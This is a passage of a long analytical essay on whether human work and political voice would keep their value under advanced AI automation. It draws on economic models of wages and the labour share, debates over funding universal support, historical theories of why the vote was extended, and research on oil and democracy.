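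Dispersed control would protect people best if some of the controllers were governments that still answered to voters. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered this fairly likely in an essay from early 2025. He argued that if many rivals owned AI, perhaps nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. Voters who now reject wealth taxes might welcome them if the alternative was living under immortal plutocrats. People would then escape both elimination and pacified dependence, as long as their votes still counted when nobody needed their work.

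### The cost of supporting everyone

Even if people lost all their leverage, supporting them might become so cheap that few controllers would object. Giving $10,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $82 trillion, about three-quarters of today's world output of roughly $110 trillion. If the payment and the population stayed the same, that share would fall as the economy grew.

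| World output | Share needed to pay everyone $10,000 | Years to reach it at 10 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 75% | 0 |
| Twice today's | 37% | 7 |
| Ten times today's | 7.5% | 24 |
| A hundred times today's | 0.75% | 48 |

A family of four would receive $40,000, far more than most families have now. At ten times today's output, supporting the whole world would take about the same share of income as rich countries spend on public pensions today.

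The calculation assumes that $10,000 keeps its purchasing power. Manufactured goods would probably get cheaper, but nobody can make much more land, and Alexander himself expected land on Earth to soar in value. Suppose $3,000 of the $10,000 pays for land, mostly through rent and food. If the economy grew a hundredfold and land became twenty times as expensive, the same standard of living would cost $67,000 per person, or 5 per cent of output, which is still affordable. But if land prices rose as fast as the economy, land alone would take 22 per cent of output however rich the world became. Energy could have the same effect if machines used it as fast as power companies could supply it.

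The world has not always paid for things it could easily afford. In 2024 about 700 million people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Giving each of them that full amount would have cost about half of 1 per cent of world output, but nobody did so. War, corrupt governments and the difficulty of reaching remote places partly explain this, as does the fact that these people had no vote in the countries that could have paid.

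### One generous owner

Supporting everyone might not require most owners to agree. In January 2026 Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocked well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" unless they got rich before AI arrived. He thought the future would almost certainly bring either annihilation or plenty, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between where a few oligarchs took everything. Even then, he argued, one generous oligarch would be enough to support everyone else. Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander told his readers that at worst they would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

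Alexander soon admitted in *Open Thread 415* that he had probably got the tone wrong, and set out the argument plainly. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People without savings could then live as well as they do now if 1 per cent of all wealth were redistributed, or 0.0001 per cent after millionfold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government, so he expects the world to reach that target.

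The figure for government is weak evidence of how controllers would treat people without power, because American taxpayers can vote for the programmes they fund. Charity is better evidence, since donors can refuse. But only about 6 per cent of American giving, or little more than 0.1 per cent of national income, goes to international causes. If the owners of an economy a hundred times larger gave to outsiders at that rate, they would cover about a sixth of the cost of paying everyone $10,000, and if the economy were a thousand times larger, they would cover all of it.

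Alexander's claim that one generous owner would be enough holds for the galaxies he was joking about, but it is too strong for an economy confined to Earth. Suppose 1,000 people share all the world's income equally, and a generous one gives away a tenth of hers every year. Her gift is 0.01 per cent of world output. If output were a hundred times today's level, it would take 75 such donors to pay everyone $10,000 a year. One donor could do it alone only if output reached about 7,500 times today's level.

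Still, 75 donors in a thousand is not an absurd hope. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that 236 billionaires had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth. Another thought that even selfish billionaires might pay for the status of having given everyone a comfortable life.

Other readers doubted that promises would be kept. A donor could break a pledge, or the wealth could go to people who had never made one. One reader noted that workers can now turn down a bad offer, whereas a future government could halve the basic income of anyone with the wrong politics. Another defended the rich by recalling that wealthy Romans had competed to pay for games and public buildings. The same reader added that these Romans also gave money and legal help in return for political support, which people with no political power would be unable to offer.

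Savings are vulnerable too. One of the readers observed that citizens can vote themselves an income if the present political order survives, and that they have little reason to expect anyone to respect their property if it does not.

Competition could also favour owners who give nothing. As with rival states, the danger depends on whether the cost is fixed or slows growth. Suppose two owners start equal, earn 20 per cent a year on their capital and reinvest it. One also pays a fixed yearly bill to support people, which at first takes 7.5 per cent of her income. Because the bill stays the same while her income grows, she never falls more than 7.5 per cent behind her rival. She could usually survive that gap, though it might decide a war between near-equals. If she instead gives away 7.5 per cent of her growing income each year, so that the people she supports share in the growth, she will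 be about half her rival's size after fifty years. Competing owners may therefore be able to keep people comfortable, but would find it much harder to let them keep their share of the world's wealth.

Cheap support and generous owners would make elimination less likely, but they would not prevent pacified dependence. Pettit's objection applies to any gift the giver can take back, whether it is a large apartment or a moon. Recipients would escape dependence only if they also had votes that counted, or legal guarantees that the owners could not undo. Alexander does not claim otherwise. In *Open Thread 415* he called coups, oligarchy and gradual disempowerment serious concerns, but said they had more to do with freedom and democracy than with poverty.

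### When people are no longer needed but support is still expensive

Slow adoption of AI would protect people by keeping most of them in work, although supporting everyone would remain expensive. If AI spreads very fast instead, they may lose their work, but output could grow enough to support them easily.

People would be in most danger between these two cases. If machines took most jobs while world output only doubled, paying everyone $10,000 would cost 37 per cent of that output. The owners would have a strong reason to refuse, and the people who needed the money would already have lost much of their power to insist. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries AI takes over may have a very bad time before growth reaches them, and he advises keeping some savings. He calls their suffering temporary, but it might last if they lost their leverage during those years and could not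 claim a share of the later wealth.

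## Would human work lose its value?

People who fear that the few who control the technology could do without the rest of humanity assume that machines will cause human work to lose most of its value. Economists have modelled this change, and their results depend heavily on whether machines make workers more useful or replace them.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

Employment, wages and the labour share tend to move together, but they can diverge. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and its workers earn 60 of them. Thirty years later it produces 1,000 units, and the same number of workers earn 120. Wages have doubled, but the labour share has fallen from 60 per cent to 12 per cent.

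Those workers are richer but probably have less leverage. A strike works by stopping production, so its force depends on how much of the country's output workers can withhold, however well they are paid. If machines could produce most of the 1,000 units without them, the machines' owners could wait for the strikers to run out of money.

The labour share is only a rough guide to this power, because it measures how much workers are paid, not how much damage they could do by striking. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of national income, yet they can ground every airliner in a country. A country could also employ many musicians, and a strike by all of them would disrupt little besides music.

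### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to capital in production. The number r sets how easily capital can replace labour. If r is 1, its highest possible value, capital and labour are perfect substitutes. If r is below zero, they are complements, like hammers and hands, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

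The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), also measures how easily capital and labour replace each other, but in terms of how firms respond to prices. When r is 0.5, the elasticity is 2, so if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 2 per cent more capital per worker.

In a competitive market, firms hire people until the last hour of work adds only as much output as it costs. The wage is therefore (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r). Multiplying the wage by L gives the total paid to workers, and dividing that by Y gives the labour share:

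(1 − a)L^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

If a = 0.4, r = 0.5 and labour is fixed at one unit, the labour share is 60 per cent with one unit of capital. With 100 units of capital, K^r is 10, so the expression in brackets is 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 and the labour share falls to 0.6/4.6, or 13 per cent. Output grows from 1 to about 21, and the wage rises by a factor of 4.6, from 0.6 to 2.76.

If everyone had stopped work at the start, output would have fallen by 84 per cent. With 100 units of capital, it would fall by only 24 per cent. Other values of r give very different results.

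| When capital per worker rises from 1 to 100 | Labour share | Wage | Output lost if everyone then stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (r = −1) | Rises from 60% to 99% | Rises 2.7 times | 100% |
| Good substitutes (r = 0.5) | Falls from 60% to 13% | Rises 4.6 times | 24% |
| Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | Falls from 60% to 1.5% | Does not change | 1.5% |

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital and labour have been complements until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that the economy was short of labour. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to make capital a substitute for labour, which would move the economy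 to a lower row of the table.

### When a machine can do the whole job

Suppose a machine can do everything a warehouse worker does, at the same speed, and costs $8 an hour to buy and run. No firm will pay a worker more than $8 an hour for long. If the machine's cost falls to $2 an hour, the most the worker can earn in that job also falls to $2.

Workers who keep their jobs can still lose much of their pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers, such as translators and customer service staff. These workers stay employed, but their wages fall with the price of AI. The wages of doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but does not replace, grow in line with the economy, and the wages of engineers who build AI grow faster. A workforce divided in this way would find it hard to act together, because the workers with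 the most leverage would be gaining from the change.

Optimists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or give 20 haircuts, while a person can write one report or give two haircuts. The person is worse at both, but much less so at haircuts. If he spends an hour cutting hair, he saves the machine six minutes, in which it can write ten reports. Both sides can gain if he trades haircuts for reports.

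The principle is correct, but it does not determine how much he will earn. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the six minutes he saves in an hour of work are worth $1, so nobody has a reason to pay him more. Ten hours' work would earn him $10. That would buy plenty of reports, but he could not live on it if food and a room cost $15 a day. If machine time became cheaper while land and food did not, he would be worse off. An employer might not hire him even for $1 if supervising him cost more than he saved.

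### Paid for the computing they save

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a whole economy on this principle. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AGI can do any kind of work with enough computing resources, or compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit.

He distinguishes between bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where so many of them want to do it that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

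Restrepo points out that comparative advantage does not keep people and machines in separate trades when one side is much larger than the other. If there are enough machines, some will cut hair alongside people, and the cost of machine time will set the price of a haircut.

People still earn something in this economy, because an hour of their work frees compute for another use. But human work now simply adds to machine work, whereas each used to make the other more valuable. Labour's share of income cannot exceed the compute needed to replace everyone's work, divided by the sum of that amount and all the compute in the economy. As compute grows, this limit falls towards zero.

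By Restrepo's figures, this could take a long time. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all of today's computers together about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. If it doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. Each further doubling would then roughly halve the limit on the labour share. The estimate is very rough, since a program might do a job with far less computation than a brain uses.

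Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but after AGI "we would not be missed". People might earn more by then than they do now, but a strike would achieve almost nothing.

### Why wages could fall before machines do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work down into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need for each. As computing improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. People can do all the tasks, and the economy needs every kind of task to produce its goods.

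Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But it also moves workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down once there are more than enough workers for those that remain.

In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. Wages climb faster and faster until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Wages start to fall at about 83 per cent, and have dropped by roughly 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. Only people can still do the remaining 9 per cent, but that work can't employ everyone. Some people have to take jobs that machines can also do, for no more than it would cost to use a machine, and competition brings everyone else's wages down to the same level.

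Investment can prevent or reverse the fall in wages. More machines can do more of the automated tasks, which makes the tasks that still need people scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of the race.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
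| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values imply that wages in the two AGI scenarios eventually fall to a little over a third of their initial level and stay there, while output grows by 18 per cent a year, doubling about every four years.

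These results assume that automation is the only way technology improves. If AI also speeds up research, everything becomes more productive, including human work, and wages can rise again. Scarce land or minerals push wages down. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that takes 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, where there are always some tasks that machines cannot do.

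Restrepo seems to contradict them, because he proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. He imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. Since they could earn their old wages there, the wider economy must pay at least as much.

The two results are compatible because they assume different starting points. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no compute, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do 61 per cent of tasks and plentiful capital has made human work valuable. In their model too, people earn as much under full automation as they would if nothing were automated, but they lose the extra pay they received from working alongside machines while production still required human labour.

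A real zone without AGI would also need farmland, tractors and power stations, and the owners of AGI could outbid it for all of them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other limited resources matter. He replies that income from wages and land together would still rise, but that would not help people who own no land.

### Would labour's share fall to zero?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs break it up. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because each new machine made workers relatively scarcer and so raised their wages. But they argue that under full automation, when production no longer requires workers, new machines would stop raising wages and the owners' share of income would rise towards 100 per cent.

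Incomes would then be at least as unequal as ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth scores 0.75 and shares in listed companies score over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Many others own little besides a house, which Trammell and Patel think would have little use in an economy of robot factories.

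Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown by importing equipment that makes their plentiful, cheap labour more productive, but this would bring little advantage if labour no longer mattered. Whole countries could become economically unnecessary, including many with little capital or natural wealth to sell instead of labour.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. He argues that reaching 100 per cent would require either capital that substitutes perfectly for labour or capital that grows forever. Owners keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss in value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress makes AI equipment obsolete sooner, so the progress that replaces workers could also slow the build-up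 of machines.

In the earlier example with r = 0.5, another unit of capital at first adds 0.4 units of output a year, a return of 40 per cent. The return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 16 per cent. If machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year and owners want 4 per cent for waiting, they need a return of 14 per cent. The return always exceeds that, so they keep investing and the labour share shrinks towards zero. If machines lose 20 per cent of their value each year, owners need 24 per cent and stop adding capital at nine units per worker. Labour then keeps a third of all income, and a general strike would cut output by 56 per cent.

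Albrecht's objection therefore matters for leverage, but it is unclear how long it would hold. He acknowledges that robots building robots could make machines cheaper to replace, which would lower the return that owners need. Equipment might also become obsolete more slowly once AI stopped improving so fast. But he is wrong that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. People would still earn a wage, although wages would be a tiny part of a much larger economy (see the last row of the first table).

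In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. For example, a permanent class of owners is possible only if property rights survive the change, and Duvenaud has warned that they could erode.

The owners of AI software might not gain the most either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that software needs hardware, such as chips and robots, to produce anything. Because hardware takes materials and time to build, while software can be copied almost instantly, hardware becomes the bottleneck in the model and its owners eventually receive nearly all income. If AI remains a tool that needs human workers, labour keeps a stable share of income.

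### Work that people want other people to do

Customers sometimes want a human worker even when a machine is just as good. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for. He uses such goods to question his and Patel's earlier assumption of full automation. If people spent 20 per cent of their income on human musicians, athletes and carers, the labour share could not fall below roughly 20 per cent, however good the machines became.

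This would keep many people in work, perhaps on good pay, but it would give them much less leverage than the same share of income gives them now. If every musician went on strike, the owners of power stations and robot factories would lose the music but none of their electricity or output.

Korinek and Suh consider a related possibility, in which society reserves some jobs that machines could do, such as priest and judge, for people. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Keeping human judges would also protect people's power, because judges can refuse to approve an arrest or a seizure of property.

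### What the labour market shows so far

Most work still needs people, so current data can only show whether the early steps towards automation have begun. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

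Their finding fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms will stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. But the 13 per cent figure is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean that 13 per cent of young workers lost their jobs to AI. Some may have found work elsewhere. The figure also measures only employment, and a small group can lose jobs while overall wages and labour's share of income hardly change.

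Remote work is a competing explanation. Most jobs that AI can help with are done at a computer, so people can also do them from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose senior staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less training. Rising interest rates from 2022 also hurt technology companies, which employ many young people in jobs exposed to AI.

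Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that their results held when they excluded remote jobs, which suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation. A stronger test would track the gap as firms change their remote-work policies. The gap should narrow where staff return to the office if remote work is the cause. If AI is the cause, the gap should widen and reach older workers as AI systems improve.

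Labour share figures cover the whole economy but are weaker evidence about causes. In late 2025, American workers received about 54 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since official records began in 1947. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* assumes a fall of about five percentage points in labour's share of national income. It calculates that, with American national income at roughly $30 trillion a year, this costs workers $1.5 trillion a year, or nearly $10,000 each.

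Much of the decline in labour's share of income came in the 2000s, long before chatbots. Economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people. For more direct evidence about AI, Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions. But Growiec and colleagues also say that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses, such as programming.

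We can't tell from current wages and hiring whether full automation is coming. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, wages rise fastest shortly before they collapse, so healthy wages in 2026 are weak evidence that people will still be needed. A poor job market for graduates is equally weak evidence that human work is becoming unnecessary, because the job market can recover after a burst of automation.

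If capital is starting to replace labour across the whole economy, owners should be able to keep adding machines without their returns falling much, and capital's share of income should rise as they do so. Economic growth should also speed up, but Trammell and Patel point out that it has been roughly steady for centuries in the leading economies.

Another sign would be machines needing less and less human work to produce more machines, which Trammell discusses in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*. An economist could count the hours of human work behind each new robot, including those of miners, truck drivers and the people who build the factories. If that number kept falling towards zero, people would be losing their leverage over production even if their wages were still rising.

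## Does political voice depend on being useful?

Most of the pessimistic theories assume that people have a say in government because somebody needs them. This claim applies to the past as well as the future, and historians, economists and political scientists have tested parts of it.

### Votes as insurance against revolt

The best-known argument that political voice depends on being useful is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In the nineteenth century the elites of Britain, France and Sweden gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson think the elites did this to avoid revolution, because the poor would not have believed a mere promise to share wealth.

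In their model a rich minority governs and a poor majority can revolt, take over the country's productive wealth and divide it. Revolt pays if

μ > λh/H

Here μ is the fraction of the wealth that would survive the revolution, λ is the fraction of people who are poor, h is what each poor person owns and H is average wealth per person. The right-hand side is the share of the country's wealth that the poor already own.

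Suppose incomes average $1,000 a year, and 80 per cent of people are poor and together receive 30 per cent of all income. Each poor person then has $375 a year. If 40 per cent of income would survive a revolution and the poor would share it equally, each would have $500, so they would gain by revolting. If only 20 per cent would survive, each would have $250 and be better off not revolting.

The rich could buy off the poor. A 40 per cent tax on everyone, shared out equally, would raise a poor person's income to $625, which is more than they would get from a revolution. But the poor can revolt only now and then, when a war or a slump has weakened the government, and in other years the rich have no reason to pay. If a revolt is possible one year in twenty, the payments average $12.50 a year, and the poor do better to revolt while they can. Giving the poor the vote solves this because a poor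 majority can go on setting the tax after the danger has passed.

In quiet years μ is zero, and the rich neither pay anything nor share power. A reliable automated police force could make every year quiet.

Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that the rich can keep power where the poor threaten revolt nearly all the time, because everyone can see that the threat will force the rich to keep redistributing money. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, and Bismarck gave German workers social insurance while Prussian landowners kept control of the state. People who can always threaten revolt may therefore get a welfare state without much say in how it is run.

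The condition for revolt is too easy to meet. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth, so by this formula they should revolt even if doing so would destroy 97 per cent of all wealth. They don't, partly because rebels can lose and die, whereas in the model a revolution always succeeds and nobody has to worry that others will stay at home. Acemoglu and Robinson also corrected their proposition on when each outcome occurs, in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) disputed how best to repair it. The basic idea, that giving people the vote is a more believable promise than offering them future payments, is easier to defend than the exact thresholds.

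The historical evidence in "Why did the West extend the franchise?" is mixed. Riots in Hyde Park preceded the British reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and Swedish conservatives accepted reform in November 1918, with revolution under way in Germany. For the reform of 1832, the paper relies partly on the statement of the prime minister, Earl Grey, that he was reforming to prevent the need for revolution. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that the paper misreads Grey's statements.

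Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception to their theory for women, who were half the adult population. They accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes had changed, since the suffragettes, despite their bombing campaign, could not have started a revolution. They argue that men could afford to follow their principles because votes for women did not threaten to move much money from rich to poor. Respecting the vote on principle would cost far more if a few owners paid the taxes that the whole electorate lived on.

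### Elites who wanted more voters

An elite might also widen the vote for its own benefit. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) begins with the corruption of British politics around 1800, when some members of Parliament represented boroughs with as few as 100 voters.

Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend and 100 voters. A politician can promise £19 each to 51 of them, or he can promise to spend the money on a sewer worth £15 to every voter. He will promise the cash, because 51 voters prefer £19 to the sewer. Yet a voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the 51 can expect only about £10, so he would rather every candidate offered the sewer. If the town extends the vote to 1,000 people, the same £1,000 comes to less than £2 for each member of a majority. The sewer is still worth £15 to everyone, so promising it now wins the election. The original voters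 gain from sharing the vote, even though nobody threatened them.

British cities badly needed sewers in the 1830s. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. As the electorate grew, local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, with much of the money going to drains, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This fall would be surprising if the rich had extended the vote to prevent a revolution, though Lizzeri and Persico acknowledge they cannot measure indirect gains, such as the higher wages that legal trade unions may have won.

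Lizzeri and Persico also doubt how serious the threat of revolution was. When the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men, failed to bring off their mass demonstration in London in April 1848, Prince Albert wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke." Historians disagree about how serious the threat was. Lizzeri and Persico present their theory as an addition to Acemoglu and Robinson's. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* gives a similar account of the 1832 Reform Act, in which elites share power when they cannot pay for a valuable public project by themselves.

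These theories are less reassuring than they seem. The new voters did not have to be dangerous, but the rich still had practical reasons to care how they lived. Cholera that began in the East End of London reached the West End, and factory owners wanted workers who could read. Controllers who lived apart from everyone else and used machines instead of workers would have neither reason to care about other people's drains or schools. They might still want a large electorate to keep their own politicians honest, but a few dozen owners could probably do this by dealing with one another directly.

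### Testing the threat of revolution

Fear of revolution is hard to measure, because a government that gives way in time prevents the revolution it fears. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. News of an uprising in Paris could frighten a government in Copenhagen and encourage its opponents, whatever was happening in Denmark.

They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main measures on the 16 largest. Some versions gave more weight to countries that were nearby or spoke a related language. They compared these measures with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and with the dates of voting reforms in a wider group of 21. One more revolution abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men with the vote and a 75 per cent increase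 in the odds of a reform. If a country had a 4 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year, that increase would bring it to almost 7 per cent.

Revolutions also spread ideas, and a revolution in Paris might have inspired Danish liberals without frightening them. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, war and other possible causes, and calculated that the factors they had left out would need to be at least 2.5 times as important as those they had included to explain away the main result. This is good evidence that fear helped to extend the vote in Europe, but it leaves plenty of room for other causes, and Aidt and Jensen found some sign that war was one.

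Their version of the theory also includes repression, which always works but costs money. The elite shares power only if repression would cost it more than all future years of democracy. Suppose democracy would cost a landowner £10 a year, a loss equivalent to £200 today. He will accept reform if repression costs £250, but he will pay for soldiers if it costs £50. Machines that made repression cheaper could therefore lead governments to use force against the same threat that once won people the vote.

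It also matters who protests. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was more likely after movements led by industrial workers than after other movements or without mass protest, and this result held up well when the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence for the urban middle classes was weaker. In a summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), they added that protests dominated by peasants rarely led to democratic reforms.

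The peasants were as necessary as anyone, because they grew the food. But like the migrant workers in the Gulf, they found it hard to act together. They lived far apart and far from the capital, while factory workers met every day, had unions and could stop a city within hours. People could therefore lose much of their influence while most still had jobs, if the remaining work was scattered and could easily be interrupted without anyone noticing.

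### Soldiers, and votes taken back

Many countries extended the vote around the time they began to conscript ordinary men. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and in 1918 Britain let men who had served in the war vote at 19, while other men had to be 21.

If people gained the vote because of armies, technology may have been a large part of the reason. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) studied the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. They found that railways made very large armies possible in the nineteenth century by allowing states to move and feed them, and that missiles and precision weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century.

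They measured the size of armies, not who could vote, but the end of that phase gives a rough test. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, largely because it was sending men of that age to Vietnam. It ended conscription two years later and has never seriously considered raising the voting age back. Other democracies also ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote. So a right can outlast the need that helped create it, at least for some decades and among people who still work and pay taxes.

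Acemoglu and Robinson's model is of little help with this question because they assume that elites can never take the vote back, and elites have done so. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 but took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests. White planters needed Black workers as much as ever. They took away the vote because they controlled the state government and the courts, had armed men to support them, and no longer feared that Washington would interfere.

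People in Louisiana lost the vote even though they were useful. Eighteen-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended, which shows that voting rights can survive the loss of one kind of usefulness. Neither case shows what happens when people lose nearly all of their usefulness at once.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

States that live on oil, Drago and Laine's model for governments that live on AI, come closest to that situation.

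In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say. These governments can also afford more police and soldiers. And because oil brings in money without drawing people into factories and offices, these countries may never develop the kind of workforce that presses for democracy. Dahlum and colleagues' evidence on industrial workers makes this last explanation more plausible.

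Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, that oil states and other states differ in many ways. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so we learn little about the effect of oil by comparing it with Denmark. They instead compared each country with its own past, using records from as early as 1800. Countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some of their tests countries became more democratic.

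Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They agreed that there might have been no curse before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 oil had made dictatorships markedly less likely to become democracies. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world took over their oil industries and rulers got the money for the first time.

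Critics still dispute the broader idea that resources ruin countries. Mapon and Tsasa (2019), in *L'artefact de la malédiction des ressources naturelles*, found that mineral-rich countries do not necessarily perform badly, and that those that do all depend on a narrow range of exports. They blame leadership and governance. Matata Ponyo Mapon's experience as prime minister of Congo gives this view some weight, but it may also incline him to think that leadership matters. Their study is mainly about economic performance. The claim about democracy that has held up best is narrower: oil has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s. The evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Venezuela is the obvious worrying case, since it had been a democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez used an oil boom to strengthen his hold on the country.

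### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women in 1913, and it found oil in 1969. By then no party could govern without persuading a large part of the population, so oil money went to things that many people wanted.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed a model that helps explain why this mattered so much. In the model, as *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) describes it, a leader needs the support of a certain number of people and has to match what any challenger could offer them. He can spend money on private gifts for his supporters or on public goods, such as schools, that benefit everyone. Public goods also make people more productive, so if he taxes their income, he gets part of the money back.

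Zeilberger gives example values for a country of 10,000 people whose leader needs 300 supporters. The table shows how many units of public goods that leader provides, and adds a leader who needs 5,000 supporters. The right-hand column keeps each leader's total revenue the same, but all of it comes from a source like oil.

| Supporters the leader needs | Revenue mostly from taxing people | Same revenue, none of it from taxing people |
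|---|---|---|
| 300 | 499 | 338 |
| 5,000 | 622 | 605 |

Without taxes, the leader with 300 supporters cuts public goods by about a third and raises the gift to each supporter from 43 to 150. The leader who needs half the population changes very little, because money divided among 5,000 people does not buy much loyalty and schools are still the cheapest way to please them all.

This fits the contrast between Norway and Equatorial Guinea, and it is the best argument that a democracy could rely on AI income without neglecting its people. But the number of supporters a leader needs is fixed in the model, while the dispute is about whether a leader with automated police would still need half the population.

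Norway's experience can't settle whether political voice depends on being useful. About three-quarters of its working-age people have jobs, and most of them pay income tax. Very few work in oil, but the hospitals, ferries and ministries would stop without the rest. Norwegians therefore still have every kind of leverage they had when oil was discovered in 1969. Norway would be a much better test if the oil industry had also made their work unnecessary.

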